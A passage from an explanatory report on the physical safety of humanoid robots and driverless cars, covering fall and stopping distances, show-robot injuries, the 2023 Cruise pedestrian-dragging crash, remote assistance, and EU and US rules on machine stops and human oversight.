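If a person appears one metre away, nothing works, because the robot is still walking when it reaches them. This is the situation at a blind corner, so the robot has to respond before it sees anyone. If it creeps towards corners or waits before them, it is already nearly still when someone appears. Sensors on the walls could also alert it to a person it can't see yet. *Agility Robotics Wants To Make 500 Humanoid Robots Safe, Not Just One* (Koetsier, 2026) reports that Agility has brought in FORT Robotics, a maker of safety controls, for this kind of outside sensing. Given what happened with the external controller, the robot would have to slow down when its connection to the sensors drops, and it must not depend on that connection to stay upright.

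Sitting is therefore a poor way to avoid somebody walking briskly towards the robot, although Agility reserves it for people who are very close. It makes more sense when a person stops near the robot or works beside it. A robot that is already standing can detect such a person and sit down in 1.3 seconds. Once seated, it cannot fall far and can presumably switch off its motors. Sitting requires clear floor, because the 129-kilogram robot can trap a foot as it folds its legs.

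A stricter rule would have the robot seated before anyone comes within reach of a fall. The person walks 3.04 metres while the robot detects them, stops and sits, and the robot itself moves 0.6 metres forward. Adding the reach of the fall gives

$$1.81 + 0.6 + 3.04 = 5.45 \text{ m}$$

A robot that sat down whenever someone came within five and a half metres would get little done in a busy warehouse. Agility's graded responses avoid this by sometimes leaving the robot standing near people with its power on. That may be a reasonable trade-off, but while it stands near them, people's safety depends on the balancing system, so that system's reliability matters as much as the emergency stop's.

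### Robots that fold up or stay on wheels

The German company Neura Robotics accepts that its two-legged robot will sometimes fall and tries to control how it falls. The company's founder, David Reger, says in the Mint report that if a knee stops responding, for example, the 176-pound (80-kilogram) robot first tries to regain its balance. If it can't, he says, it collapses onto itself like an imploding building.

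Folding up on the spot would keep most people outside the area where the robot lands, because a robot that topples reaches much farther. Somebody kneeling at its feet would be little safer, and the collapse may take less than half a second. The robot also needs enough working joints to steer itself down while another joint is failing. Reger gives no test results, so it is unclear how often a fall would go as planned.

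Dexmate, a Californian company, avoids the problem by putting long arms on a wheeled base that holds the battery and electronics. Such a robot stands upright without power, so it can simply brake and switch off. It can still tip over if it brakes too hard. If its centre of mass is at height $h$ and a horizontal distance $w$ behind the front wheels, it starts to tip when the deceleration exceeds

$$a_{\text{tip}} = g\,\frac{w}{h}$$

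With $w$ at 0.3 metres and the centre of mass 0.4 metres above the floor, the limit is about 7.4 metres per second squared. With the centre of mass at 0.9 metres, the limit falls to 3.3. Keeping the heavy parts low therefore lets the robot stop much faster, although lifting a box to a high shelf reduces this advantage. Dexmate's co-founder Yuzhe Qin says the robot "will not fall", which is true only within these limits.

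Wheels currently look safer than legs for work beside people on a flat floor. Legs are more useful on stairs and rough ground. Noble Machines is developing a two-legged robot for mines and construction sites, and wants to use it in places that are dangerous for people, such as near toxic chemicals. If the robot replaces the workers there, nobody will be nearby for it to fall on.

### Two robots that people had to stop

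Accidents with humanoids so far have mostly involved smaller robots in shows. On 1 June 2026, a robot performing martial arts at an amusement park in Urumqi, in China's Xinjiang region, kicked a boy in the stomach. AI Incident Database's *Incident 1536* identifies the robot as probably a G1, made by the Chinese company Unitree, and notes that there were no clear barriers and that the cause of the kick is unknown. According to The Online Citizen's *Humanoid robot kicks child during public performance in Xinjiang* (2026), the boy was not seriously hurt, but his mother complained that staff were slow to respond. The reports do not establish who stopped the robot or how.

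A faster response would have helped the boy after the kick but could hardly have prevented it, because a kick takes a fraction of a second and looks like part of the show to an onlooker until it lands. A barrier beyond the reach of the robot's leg would have prevented the injury without any need to detect the danger.

More is known about an incident with a robot at a Haidilao hot-pot restaurant in Cupertino, California, a few weeks before 18 March. Ngo (2026), in *Dancing humanoid robot loses control, knocks over tableware*, reports that, according to an employee, someone had accidentally started a more vigorous dance. The robot was close to a table, and its arms sent plates and chopsticks flying. One worker grabbed it from behind while trying to open its control app, and two more came to help, ducking to avoid the arms. Nobody was hurt, although the robot carried on for about another minute,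 according to Fox Business' *Restaurant robot goes haywire, sends tableware flying*.

Haidilao told NBC that the robot was not malfunctioning and that staff had brought it close to the table at a guest's request, according to eWeek's *Dancing Robot Goes Haywire at California Restaurant, Sends Plates and Food Flying* (2026). This fits the employee's account. It also makes the case more useful, because the robot was performing its dance correctly but in the wrong place, and a monitor that checked only for faults would have found none.

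It also isn't clear what ended the dance. ThePrint's *A robot went rogue at a Chinese food restaurant in California* credits the three employees who held the robot while trying to deactivate it by remote control. The American Bazaar suggests that the robot may have had an emergency switch that the staff didn't know how to use. Three people could hold that robot by a strap on its neck. If they tried that with Digit 5, they could pull its 129 kilograms down on themselves, and an emergency stop that cut the power while they were holding it could also make it fall on them.

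Once a robot has fallen, cutting the power is the right response. The Online Citizen describes another G1 that lost its balance during a show earlier in 2026, thrashed on the ground and hit a man in the nose, making it bleed. The controller of a balancing robot therefore also has to recognise when the robot is down and turn off the motors instead of continuing its routine.

Humanoid makers told the Wall Street Journal in July that they knew of nobody seriously hurt by their robots. The following month, Chinese newspapers reported that a robot had kicked a five-year-old girl in the face at a science museum in Xiangyang in November 2025. She lost four teeth and needed three stitches, according to City News Service's *5-Year-Old Girl Loses 4 Teeth After Robot Kicks Her*. A staff member was steering the robot by remote control and misjudged the safe distance. *宇树机器人踢掉女孩牙齿，涉事方回应* (2026), in the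 Guangzhou newspaper 羊城晚报, adds that Unitree made the robot and that it was in a test rehearsal for a show that had not yet opened.

*5岁女童被踢掉4颗牙，运营方回应* (中国新闻周刊, China Newsweek, 2026) quotes an amusement-park manager who says the industry has no common standard for robot shows. Some operators voluntarily keep the robot on a stage or behind a rope with someone on watch. Whether anyone can trigger the emergency stop quickly often depends on the experience of whoever is on duty.

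### A standard due after the robot

A safety standard for industrial robots that balance actively is being drafted, but it probably won't be published before Digit 5 reaches its first customers. ISO 25785-1, *Robotics — Safety requirements for dynamically stable industrial mobile robots*, was a committee draft in mid-2026. TecnoAndroid's report on the September launch still describes it as under committee review, with a vote by ISO's members to follow. According to Mint, the expert panel expects to publish the standard by mid-2028, at least a year after early access to Digit 5 is due to begin.

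The draft covers robots that need active control to stay balanced and could become unstable without power, whether they have two legs, four legs or balancing wheels. It excludes robots whose speed and direction are entirely under an operator's control. Like the standard for robot arms, it applies only to workplaces that restrict public access, so it would not cover the shows in Urumqi and Xiangyang or the restaurant in Cupertino. For such settings, ISO refers to other standards, including ISO 13482 for service robots. A second part, on how to fit the robots it covers into a particular workplace, is still to come.

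In Tech Briefs, Melonee Wise, Agility's chief product officer in 2025, lists seven problems the experts still have to solve for humanoids outside a barrier: faults in the safety system, interaction with people, safety zones, safety responses, control of the load, safe arms and hands, and the detection of people. She explains that existing mobile robots stay safe mainly by keeping their distance and stopping. A humanoid also has to balance, and its job is to handle objects.

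The existing rules for robot arms leave several of these questions open. The separation distance accounts for movement only until the machine stops, but a standing humanoid can still fall on someone after that. The experts have to decide whether the distance should include the reach of a fall, or whether a sufficiently reliable balancing system makes that unnecessary. If they choose to rely on balancing, someone has to verify the balancing software as a safety function, along with the motors and battery it needs. The experts also have to define how a robot should stop when one of those parts has failed.

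## The 2023 Cruise crash in San Francisco: a fallback that caused injury

A car stays upright without power, so it can stop more safely than a humanoid, but its fallback can still hurt people. On the evening of 2 October 2023, a driverless Cruise taxi in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and stopped. It then tried to pull over, the response its designers intended for less serious collisions, and dragged her about 20 feet (6 metres) underneath it. She survived with severe injuries.

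The taxi belonged to Cruise, a company mostly owned by General Motors. Cruise commissioned two investigations and later filed them with a Californian regulator (Cruise, 2024). The law firm Quinn Emanuel examined what the company knew and what it told the authorities, and the engineering consultancy Exponent analysed the technical causes. Koopman (2024), in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, merges their timelines and advises readers to assume that both reports present the company as favourably as possible.

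### The crash second by second

The woman was crossing against a "Do Not Walk" signal. She had walked through the taxi's lane and stopped in the next one, where oncoming traffic blocked her way. A human-driven Nissan hit her there and threw her in front of the taxi. Times in the table start when the taxi hit her.

| Seconds | Taxi's speed | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| −2.9 | 17.6 mph | The Nissan hits the woman at 21.7 mph |
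| −0.78 | 18.4 mph | She lands in the taxi's lane, 21.5 feet (6.6 metres) ahead |
| −0.25 | 19.1 mph | The taxi's software commands braking and steering |
| 0 | 18.6 mph | The front bumper hits her |
| 0.23 | Slowing | The left front wheel runs over her |
| 1.78 | 0 mph | The taxi stops |
| 1.83 | Up to 7.7 mph | It sets off again, dragging her |
| 5.8 | Pulling over | The software detects a fault and begins a second stop |
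| 8.8 | 0 mph | The taxi comes to its final stop |

Exponent calculated that to avoid hitting her, the taxi would have needed to start braking at least 0.78 seconds before impact, just as she landed in its lane. The software reacted about half a second later than that. Exponent doubts that a human driver would have done better, since people take at least 1.1 seconds to respond even to hazards they expect.

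Almost two seconds before the Nissan hit the woman, the software's predicted paths for them showed a possible collision. But the software checked only whether either of them would enter the taxi's path.

The second movement is harder to excuse. Exponent writes that an attentive human driver would have noticed the impact and would not have driven on without investigating.

### Why the taxi moved again

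After a collision, the software chose between an emergency stop and milder responses, based partly on what the taxi had hit and on which side. It treated everything except motor vehicles and other large objects as a possible pedestrian, so its repeated failure to recognise the woman as a pedestrian didn't affect its response, but its mistake about her position did.

The software used the woman's tracked position from just before the collision to work out which side of the taxi had hit her. By then the taxi's body hid most of her from its lidar, leaving only one raised leg, bent towards the next lane, in view. The software therefore placed her beside the taxi instead of in front of it, and chose an "outermost lane stop", which moves the car out of traffic.

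A map error also contributed. The taxi was already in the outermost lane and didn't need to move before stopping. But the map had the wrong label for the edge of that lane, so the software looked for a stopping place further on. With a correct map, the taxi would presumably have stayed where it was, even though the software had misidentified the type of collision.

There was plenty of evidence that something was wrong. A side camera showed the woman's feet and lower legs throughout, and the software briefly detected her legs but didn't track them. Two seconds after the taxi set off, a wheel slipped because her body was holding the car back. The taxi finally stopped because a monitor detected that its left rear wheel had turned by a different amount from the others. The monitor took four seconds to do this, and it registered a wheel fault without detecting the woman. Otherwise, according to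 Quinn Emanuel, the taxi could have continued for up to 100 feet (30 metres).

Exponent found no hardware failure or software fault that could have contributed to the crash. The pullover worked but was the wrong response, so a safety rating for it would have been little help.

### What "minimal risk condition" means

The pullover was meant to bring the taxi to a minimal risk condition. This is the term for a safe state in SAE J3016, which defines the vocabulary of automated driving. Koopman quotes its definition as a "stable stopped" condition "to reduce the risk of crash". He points out that the risk need not be minimal, and that safety is outside J3016's stated scope.

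Cruise used several responses to reach this condition after a fault. They depended on how well the car could still drive.

| Level | Fault | Response |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Harmless | Carry on until the end of the shift |
| 2 | Tolerable fault in a safety system | Finish the trip under stricter limits, then return for repair |
| 3 | Driving ability at risk | Pull over at the side of the road |
| 4 | Main driving system partly lost | Slow gradually while steering away from places such as junctions |
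| 5 | Main driving system completely lost | Stop quickly in the lane |

For most faults, such as a camera failing on an ordinary street, stopping at the roadside makes sense because a car that stops in its lane may block an ambulance or be hit from behind. San Francisco had also criticised Cruise for stranded taxis that obstructed traffic and emergency crews, and Koopman suggests that this pressure may have influenced the fallback's design.

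But the levels don't account for who is near the car. They suit a faulty car with nobody underneath it. J3016's definition has a similar gap, because it concerns the risk of a crash. Once a car has run someone over, its next movement may be a greater danger than another crash.

### What the remote staff could have done

Cruise also had contractors at a centre in Arizona who could help its cars remotely. In Koopman's timeline, they connected to the taxi within five seconds of the impact, when it was already pulling over. A Cruise employee interviewed them more than a week later. According to the employee's notes, one had seen the woman "flung onto hood" and heard bumps, and another had seen the taxi pulling over.

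Quinn Emanuel could not verify this, because one of the two declined an interview and the other didn't respond. Fortune (2024) reports that the investigation never established exactly what the remote team saw.

Whatever the remote staff saw, they connected too late to prevent the second movement, which began 0.05 seconds after the first stop. They could hardly have shortened it either. If they connected after five seconds, the taxi began to stop by itself 0.8 seconds later, and even a person on board usually needs two or three seconds to take over. Cruise told regulators that the staff gave their first input only after the final stop.

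The remote staff could still have called for help, but Koopman found no sign that anyone at Cruise or its contractors contacted the emergency services. A bystander did, and rescuers arrived about eight minutes after the crash. The rescuers spoke to the remote staff through the taxi and asked them to keep it still.

Information also spread slowly within Cruise, which at first rated the crash as minor. The dragging became widely known in the company only after 3:45 the next morning, when an engineer worked it out from the remote centre's data. Cruise then failed to point out the dragging in its first meetings with state and federal regulators. California suspended Cruise's permit for driverless cars on 24 October, citing the taxi's behaviour and this omission.

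### Remote assistance in 2026

Waymo's chief safety officer told a US Senate hearing on 4 February 2026 that the company's remote staff provide guidance but do not drive the cars, according to The Straits Times' *Waymo admits its robotaxis call Filipino ‘response agents’ for help* (2026). The car requests information, and its software can accept or reject the answer. Senator Edward Markey objected that information could reach workers overseas too late.

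The connection itself is fairly fast. Blasting News' *Waymo* (2026), an Italian report from a weaker source, gives an average delay of about 150 milliseconds for staff in the United States and 250 for those abroad. At 7.7 mph, the speed the Cruise taxi reached, a car travels half a metre in 150 milliseconds and 0.9 metres in 250. Either distance is too far if someone is under the car, but a remote assistant needs much longer than that to understand the scene. The assistant may have been helping another car a moment earlier, and has to work out what has just happened from a few camera pictures.

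The remote staff are also shared among many vehicles. Futurism's *Here's How Many Remote Operators Waymo Has Per Self-Driving Taxi* reports that Waymo had about 70 remote assistants on duty at any time in February 2026 for 3,000 vehicles, or one for every 43. About half of the assistants were in the Philippines. The 70 include a separate team, based only in the United States, that deals with collisions and the police. *Waymo Plans to Increase Its Robotaxi Fleet Fivefold* (Herger, 2026) reports that the fleet had grown to between 4,000 and 4,500 vehicles by October, so the February ratio may be out of date.

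One assistant for every 43 cars can be enough if requests are short and spread out. Suppose each of the 3,000 cars needs help once an hour for one minute. On average, 50 of the 70 assistants would be busy, and a car would rarely have to wait. But if a power cut knocks out the traffic lights and 300 cars need help at once, the last of them would wait about four minutes, even if all 70 assistants handled only those requests. A car's fallback therefore has to remain safe for much longer than the usual waiting time.

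Remote help can also fail after it arrives. Blasting News describes a Waymo car that got stuck near a roadside fire on a motorway in August 2025, despite remote assistance. A highway patrol officer drove it to a car park about 30 minutes after the call. Police or firefighters had to move stuck Waymo cars at least six times. The NTSB reported another case in which a remote assistant told a car to continue past a school bus whose warning lights were flashing.

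More staff wouldn't solve all of this. The Star's *Waymo is growing faster than ever. So are its glitches* (2026) reports that Waymo's cars keep encountering situations they have no set response for. The software then has to detect that the car needs help, which the Cruise taxi's software failed to do.

### What Cruise changed

Cruise recalled the software in 950 vehicles in November 2023. According to the recall report that Quinn Emanuel quotes, the collision detection system could make a car pull over when it should have stayed still. This could happen after a collision with a pedestrian who was low on the ground in the car's path.

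Cruise said its new software would have kept the taxi still on 2 October. According to Vehicle Safety Recalls' *Cruise Llc*, a copy of the official record, the company sent the update to its human-supervised test cars and would install it in the driverless cars before they returned to service.

The update addresses the right problem, but Cruise's statement covers only a crash whose details the company already knew. It doesn't show what the software would do if a different error caused it to misjudge where a person was.

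### Staying still when in doubt

Koopman proposes more generally that a car should not move after a collision until it is clear where every vulnerable person nearby is, including anyone who might be underneath the car. His follow-up article, *Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap* (2024), points out that waiting for remote confirmation would have prevented the dragging.

A simple comparison shows when waiting is worthwhile. Let $p$ be the probability that someone is under or against the car, and $H_{\text{move}}$ the harm if it then moves. Let $q$ be the probability that another vehicle hits the car while it waits, and $H_{\text{stay}}$ the harm from that. The car should stay where it is if

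$$p \, H_{\text{move}} > q \, H_{\text{stay}}$$

Suppose a car standing in a city lane for 30 seconds has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being hit, and that such a collision is as harmful as dragging a person. The car should then move only if the chance that someone is underneath it is below 1 in 1,000. That chance is probably below 1 in 1,000 after a camera fault on an empty street, but it is far higher after the car hits something its own software treats as a possible pedestrian.

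Thirty seconds would probably have been enough in San Francisco, because the remote staff connected within five seconds. But the car should stay still until it receives clear confirmation that it can move, even if nobody responds. The first video Cruise's staff received was three seconds long and showed only the collision, so someone who watched it and saw nothing under the car could not have ruled out that the woman was there.

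### On a railway crossing

A car stopped on a railway crossing is a hard test for this rule. If a train is coming, $q$ is close to one, and staying could kill everyone in the car as well as anyone underneath. Moving is then better, even if someone may be under the car.

The car doesn't have to move immediately, however. Suppose the warning lights start 20 seconds before the train arrives and the car has to travel 10 metres to clear the track. At an acceleration of 2 metres per second squared, this takes 3.2 seconds. Allowing a three-second safety margin, the car can wait almost 14 seconds before setting off. If a remote assistant connects after five seconds, they have nearly nine seconds to look for a person and choose the safer direction. If no answer comes, the car should leave the track anyway.

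The rule therefore needs an exception for places where standing still is likely to kill someone. This exception creates a new risk that the software will wrongly conclude the car is on a crossing. The Cruise taxi moved partly because of a map error, so the map alone shouldn't trigger the exception. A camera could confirm the location by detecting the barriers or flashing lights.

### With someone trapped

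The woman was still in danger after the taxi's final stop, because one of its tyres was resting on at least one of her legs. Driving in either direction could have made her injuries worse, so the best the taxi could do was hold its brakes and get help quickly. Firefighters lifted the taxi off her with heavy rescue tools.

The situation is different when a robot arm has clamped someone's hand against a table. If the arm holds still, it may keep squeezing, and waiting for a remote assistant would prolong the injury. Its controller usually has a record of the movement that led to the clamping, so the arm can often release the hand by reversing that movement for a few centimetres. Designers need to test this response with the actual tool, because a hook or a pair of scissors could injure the hand again as the arm moves back.

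Longer recovery movements need the same caution as the taxi's pullover. In one of the failure-detector tests, a robot arm returned to its starting position, which was a sensible fallback in the laboratory. If a worker's arm were in the way, the same movement could injure the worker, so the robot should first stop and check that its path is clear.

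## European law: what the Machinery Regulation and the AI Act require

European Union law sets requirements for how a machine stops, how it protects people nearby and who can interrupt it. This gives manufacturers who sell robots there less freedom than Cruise had, whose own engineers decided how a taxi should respond to a collision. For most machines, these requirements are in *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), the Machinery Regulation. It excludes aircraft and ordinary road vehicles, which have their own laws.

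Suppose a manufacturer sells a wheeled robot with one arm to a European warehouse. A VLA model drives it along the aisles and picks goods from the shelves. A second neural network looks for people in the camera images and stops the robot when someone comes too close. The manufacturer trains both networks before the sale, and neither learns afterwards.

### Which rules apply when

The Machinery Regulation applies from 20 January 2027, when it replaces a 2006 directive. Dealers can keep selling robots that the manufacturer placed on the market under the directive before that date.

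The AI Act of 2024 adds requirements for "high-risk" AI systems, which include some AI safety components in machines. All of the Act was due to apply by 2 August 2027, so the robot would have come under both laws. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, entered into force on 27 July 2026 and postponed the high-risk requirements for AI in products to 2 August 2028. It also moved machinery to a different section of the AI Act's list of product laws, so most of the Act, including Article 14 on human oversight, no longer applies to machinery directly.

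Instead, the European Commission must add health and safety requirements to the Machinery Regulation that reflect those in the AI Act. It does this through delegated acts, supplementary rules that take effect unless the European Parliament or the Council objects.

| Robot placed on the market | Rules for the robot |
|---|---|
| Before 20 January 2027 | The 2006 directive |
| From 20 January 2027 | The Machinery Regulation |
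| From 2 August 2028 at the latest | The Machinery Regulation with added requirements for high-risk AI |

For up to 18 months, then, the robot will have to meet the Machinery Regulation's own rules on supervision but no rules modelled on Article 14. EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026), an article from a French organisation that follows workplace safety in Europe, describes the aim as reorganising the obligations without removing them, but says the result depends on what the delegated acts contain.

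### A defined task and movement space

The Machinery Regulation has special rules for autonomous machines with "self-evolving behaviour", a disputed term that may cover this robot. The control system of such a machine must not let it act beyond its "defined task and movement space". The control system must also record data on the safety software's decisions, and the manufacturer must be able to show that data to the authorities for a year. It must be possible to correct the machine at all times to keep it safe.

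The movement space is fairly easy to enforce, because a geometric filter can keep the gripper inside a box and the wheels inside marked aisles. The task is harder to enforce with a VLA model, because the model accepts instructions in ordinary language. If a worker asks the robot to hand over an open knife, the filter can't determine whether the request is part of picking goods.

Neither the robot nor the people operating it may change its settings or rules in a way that could create a hazard, even while it is learning. Retraining the robot could also make the warehouse legally responsible for it. If the manufacturer didn't foresee the change, and it creates a hazard that requires new protective devices and changes to the safety controls, the warehouse takes on the manufacturer's obligations and must have the robot assessed again.

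The regulation also requires that errors in the control system's logic not lead to hazardous situations. A learned policy cannot guarantee this by itself, so the manufacturer needs a separate safeguard that works even when the policy is wrong. If the state of the art does not allow manufacturers to meet an objective, they must come as close to it as possible, though how close that is can be disputed.

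### Stopping and contact with people

The arm needs an emergency stop that people can reach quickly and that works in every operating mode. The stop must end the danger "as quickly as possible, without creating additional risks", and may trigger protective movements where necessary. A humanoid could therefore sit down before its power goes off. The regulation accepts emergency stops only as a backup to other safeguards.

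These emergency-stop rules don't apply to driving, which has its own requirements. The robot must be able to brake safely at any load and speed, and on any floor and slope, that the manufacturer allows. It also has to work in an enclosed zone, detect people and obstacles nearby, or do both if the risk assessment calls for it. If people walk in the same warehouse aisles, the robot needs to detect them.

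For moving parts such as the arm, the manufacturer has two main options in a shared space. It can design the parts so that contact won't cause an accident, as power and force limiting does. Or it can fit protective devices, which must ensure that nobody can reach the parts while they are still moving, which is also the purpose of the separation distance.

If a component of a protective device fails, the moving parts must stop. This rule covers faults such as a broken cable, but a learned detector can miss a kneeling worker while every component works normally, and in that case the rule wouldn't require the robot to stop.

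Losing power or a network connection must not create a hazard either. Agility's early Digit fell over when it lost contact with its external safety controller, so it would have had trouble meeting this requirement near people.

### What the remote supervisor may do

The European Union also regulates remote supervision of autonomous mobile machines, which it defines as machines that perform their essential safety functions without an operator's permanent involvement. Where supervision is relevant, the supervisor must receive a complete and accurate view of the machine's movement and working area, and an alert when they need to intervene because of a present or approaching danger. The machine must not operate if the supervisory function is off.

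The supervisor may only start the robot, stop it or move it to a safe position. Even these actions are allowed only while the protective devices are working and the supervisor can see the area, directly or through cameras. After a collision, a warehouse supervisor who had only a short clip, like the one Cruise's remote staff first received, would not be allowed to restart the robot.

The supervisor doesn't have to watch each robot continuously, so one person can oversee many robots, and the regulation sets no maximum. But the robot's control system must perform the safety functions by itself, even when the supervisor is giving orders. Relying on the operator, as Uber did in Tempe, would therefore not be acceptable for this robot. The regulation also directs designers to avoid monitoring that requires lengthy concentration.

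### Which learned components need an outside assessment

Manufacturers assess most machines themselves, but the European Parliament's summary of the Machinery Regulation lists six categories that need assessment by an outside body. One is safety components with self-evolving behaviour that use machine learning. Another covers such systems when they are built into a machine, in which case only the system needs the outside assessment. The obligation starts on 20 January 2027.

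The outside body is a "notified body", an independent organisation authorised to assess products. It can examine a sample of the product, approve the manufacturer's whole quality system or check each unit. If a robot maker buys a detector that has already passed, it doesn't need to have the detector assessed again.

The person detector in the example performs a safety function because it stops the robot. The VLA model moves the arm but performs no safety function, so it needs no outside assessment. Runtime assurance follows the same logic.

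It is less clear whether the detector counts as "self-evolving". Intertek (2025), a testing company, points out that the regulation gives no explicit technical definition of the term and that it may cover much more than many technologists assume. On a narrow reading, the term covers only systems that keep learning after they are sold, which would exempt this detector. The recitals, the law's introductory notes, partly support this reading because they exclude software "incapable of learning or evolving".

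On a broad reading, the requirement for outside assessment covers any safety system produced by machine learning. The European Union justifies the requirement in the recitals by citing these systems' dependence on data, opacity, autonomy and connectivity, and a network that has stopped learning is just as opaque as one that continues. The exemption also describes software programmed only to carry out certain automated functions, which fits a timer better than a trained network. The broad reading therefore seems closer to the purpose of the law, though the word "evolving" fits the narrow one better.

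| Component | Broad reading | Narrow reading |
|---|---|---|
| VLA model with no safety function | No outside assessment | No outside assessment |
| Learned person detector built in by the robot's maker | Outside assessment | Maker assesses it |
| Learned person detector sold separately | Outside assessment | Outside assessment unless harmonised standards cover it fully |

The last row follows from a separate rule for all devices that detect people. Harmonised standards are European standards that the Commission has requested to support a law. A laser scanner's maker can avoid the outside body by following harmonised standards that cover every relevant requirement, but EUROGIP reported in August 2026 that none yet dealt with AI under the Machinery Regulation.

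The choice of reading also affects human oversight. Under Article 6 of the AI Act as adopted in 2024, an AI safety component in a product is high-risk only if the product must undergo an outside assessment. A manufacturer that relies on the narrow reading could therefore argue that the requirements due in 2028 don't apply to its detector either.

### What Article 14 asks of an overseer

Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. According to the European Commission's *Article 14*, an online copy of the current text, the people assigned to this must be able to do the following, as far as is appropriate and proportionate:

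- understand what the system can and can't do, and monitor it for anomalies
- remain aware that people tend to rely too much on automated systems
- interpret its output correctly
- decide not to use it, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- intervene, or interrupt it with a stop button or similar procedure so that it halts in a safe state.

Some of these abilities suit written decisions better than physical actions. An overseer can reverse an output that rejects a job application, for instance, but not a blow from a robot arm.

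The last one assumes that a halt can be safe. A robot that has clamped someone's hand, or a humanoid that is balancing, may need to make another movement before it stops. The wording allows for this if "a halt in a safe state" includes the movements needed to reach that state.

It is also unclear which system the overseer would have to oversee. If only the person detector is high-risk, the duty, read literally, would cover the detector but not the VLA model that moves the arm. Switching off the detector alone would make the robot more dangerous, so the detector's stop procedure has to stop the whole robot.

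### Whether an automatic device can be the overseer

Article 14 of the AI Act sets no response time. It requires oversight by "natural persons", the legal term for human beings, so a robot with an excellent automatic stop but no human overseer would probably not comply.

An automatic device can handle part of the oversight. Providers can meet the oversight duty through measures built into the system, measures for the customer to carry out, or both. These measures must suit the risks and the system's autonomy. A manufacturer could therefore build in a scanner that stops the robot within 0.3 seconds and alerts a supervisor, who decides whether the robot may continue.

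The built-in stop may not be enough on its own, even though the law accepts "either one or both" types of measure, because both types are meant to enable people to oversee the system. The scanner doesn't do that unless it also gives a supervisor information or a means of control.

### Where the missing numbers come from

The Machinery Regulation does not specify how fast a robot must respond. It requires that people have time to leave the danger zone after a starting signal, and that a remote-controlled machine stop if it receives no validation signal "within a specified time", but it does not set that time. It does set a threshold for noise, which the instructions must state if it exceeds 70 decibels at a workstation.

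The law deliberately sets the objective and leaves the technical detail to harmonised standards. As with ISO 10218, manufacturers who follow a standard listed in the Official Journal are presumed to meet the requirements it covers.

| Question | Standard | Status |
|---|---|---|
| How far away must the robot detect a person? | ISO 13855, ISO 10218 | Published |
| How often may a safety function fail? | ISO 13849 | Published |
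| How should a balancing robot stop? | ISO 25785-1 | Draft, expected by mid-2028 |
| How often may a learned detector miss someone? | No harmonised AI standard under the Machinery Regulation | Missing as of August 2026 |

The standards can be used to convert the rule about moving parts into a detection distance. The warehouse robot described earlier drives at 1.2 metres per second, reacts in 0.25 seconds and brakes at 1.6 metres per second squared. If a person walks towards it at the standard 1.6 metres per second, it has to detect them 2.35 metres away, before any allowance for reaching or measurement errors. If it began braking only when a supervisor responded, after the 2.72 seconds that drivers take on average, the distance would be 9.3 metres.

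Until harmonised AI standards exist under the Machinery Regulation, the Omnibus lets manufacturers rely on those written for the AI Act. This may not help much at first, because those standards are late, which is one reason the European Union gives for postponing the high-risk requirements. The law firm Taylor Wessing (2026) advised manufacturers to base their risk assessments on current technical standards in the meantime, and to consider the state of science and technology to avoid liability.

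Even a finished standard is voluntary. A manufacturer may choose another solution if it shows in its technical file that the robot meets the legal requirements. ISO 10218 gives a presumption of conformity with the old directive, so manufacturers will have to check whether that presumption carries over to the new regulation in January.

### How American workplace rules differ

In the United States, the main duty falls on the employer who uses the robot. The Occupational Safety and Health Act of 1970 requires employers to keep workplaces free from recognised hazards that are likely to cause death or serious injury. OSHA, the agency that enforces it, has long dealt with robots through this general duty and its rules on machine guarding, without a specific standard for robots. The general duty doesn't require an outside body to assess a person detector built with machine learning before it is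 sold. The national robot standard doesn't bind employers by itself, but an inspector can use it as evidence that the industry recognises a hazard.

OSHA does have a formula for one older kind of machine. Its rule for mechanical power presses sets the minimum distance between the press and a sensor that stops it:

$$D = 63\ \text{inches per second} \times T$$

$T$ is the stopping time of the press. If $T$ is 0.3 seconds, the distance is about 480 millimetres, the same as the first term in DGUV's example for a robot arm. Lawmakers can therefore put response times into binding rules, at least for a machine that always makes the same movement.

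### General duties or fixed response times

Defenders of the European approach can argue that no single response time would suit every robot. If the warehouse robot drove at 0.3 metres per second instead of 1.2, it would need to detect the walking person only 0.8 metres away instead of 2.35. A limit strict enough for the fast robot would be needlessly strict for the slow one. Standards bodies can also adapt their formulas without waiting for lawmakers, as when the 2024 edition of ISO 13855 added a term for a machine that moves towards a person.

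Critics can reply that duties without response times can be met by someone who oversees in name only. A warehouse could give one worker 40 video feeds to watch, a working stop button and a training course on over-reliance. The worker would appear to have every ability that Article 14 lists, yet could hardly ever prevent a collision. Knowing about over-reliance wouldn't help the worker notice a failure sooner. An authority could object that such oversight isn't "effective", but it would have no required response time to cite and might object only after someone was hurt.

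The criticism is stronger against Article 14 than against the Machinery Regulation. The Regulation requires that nobody can reach moving parts while they are moving, and an inspector can test this with a stopwatch and a tape measure even though the law gives no number. Article 14 lists what people must be able to do, but not how soon. The missing time limit is less dangerous in the case of the warehouse robot because the automatic safeguards have to work without the supervisor.

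The Commission could narrow the gap in the delegated acts due by 2028 by requiring manufacturers to state which dangers they expect the overseer to handle, how long each takes to cause harm and how quickly people responded in tests. Each manufacturer would still determine its own figures, but it could no longer count a supervisor who needs three seconds to respond as protection against a robot arm that can hit someone in half a second.
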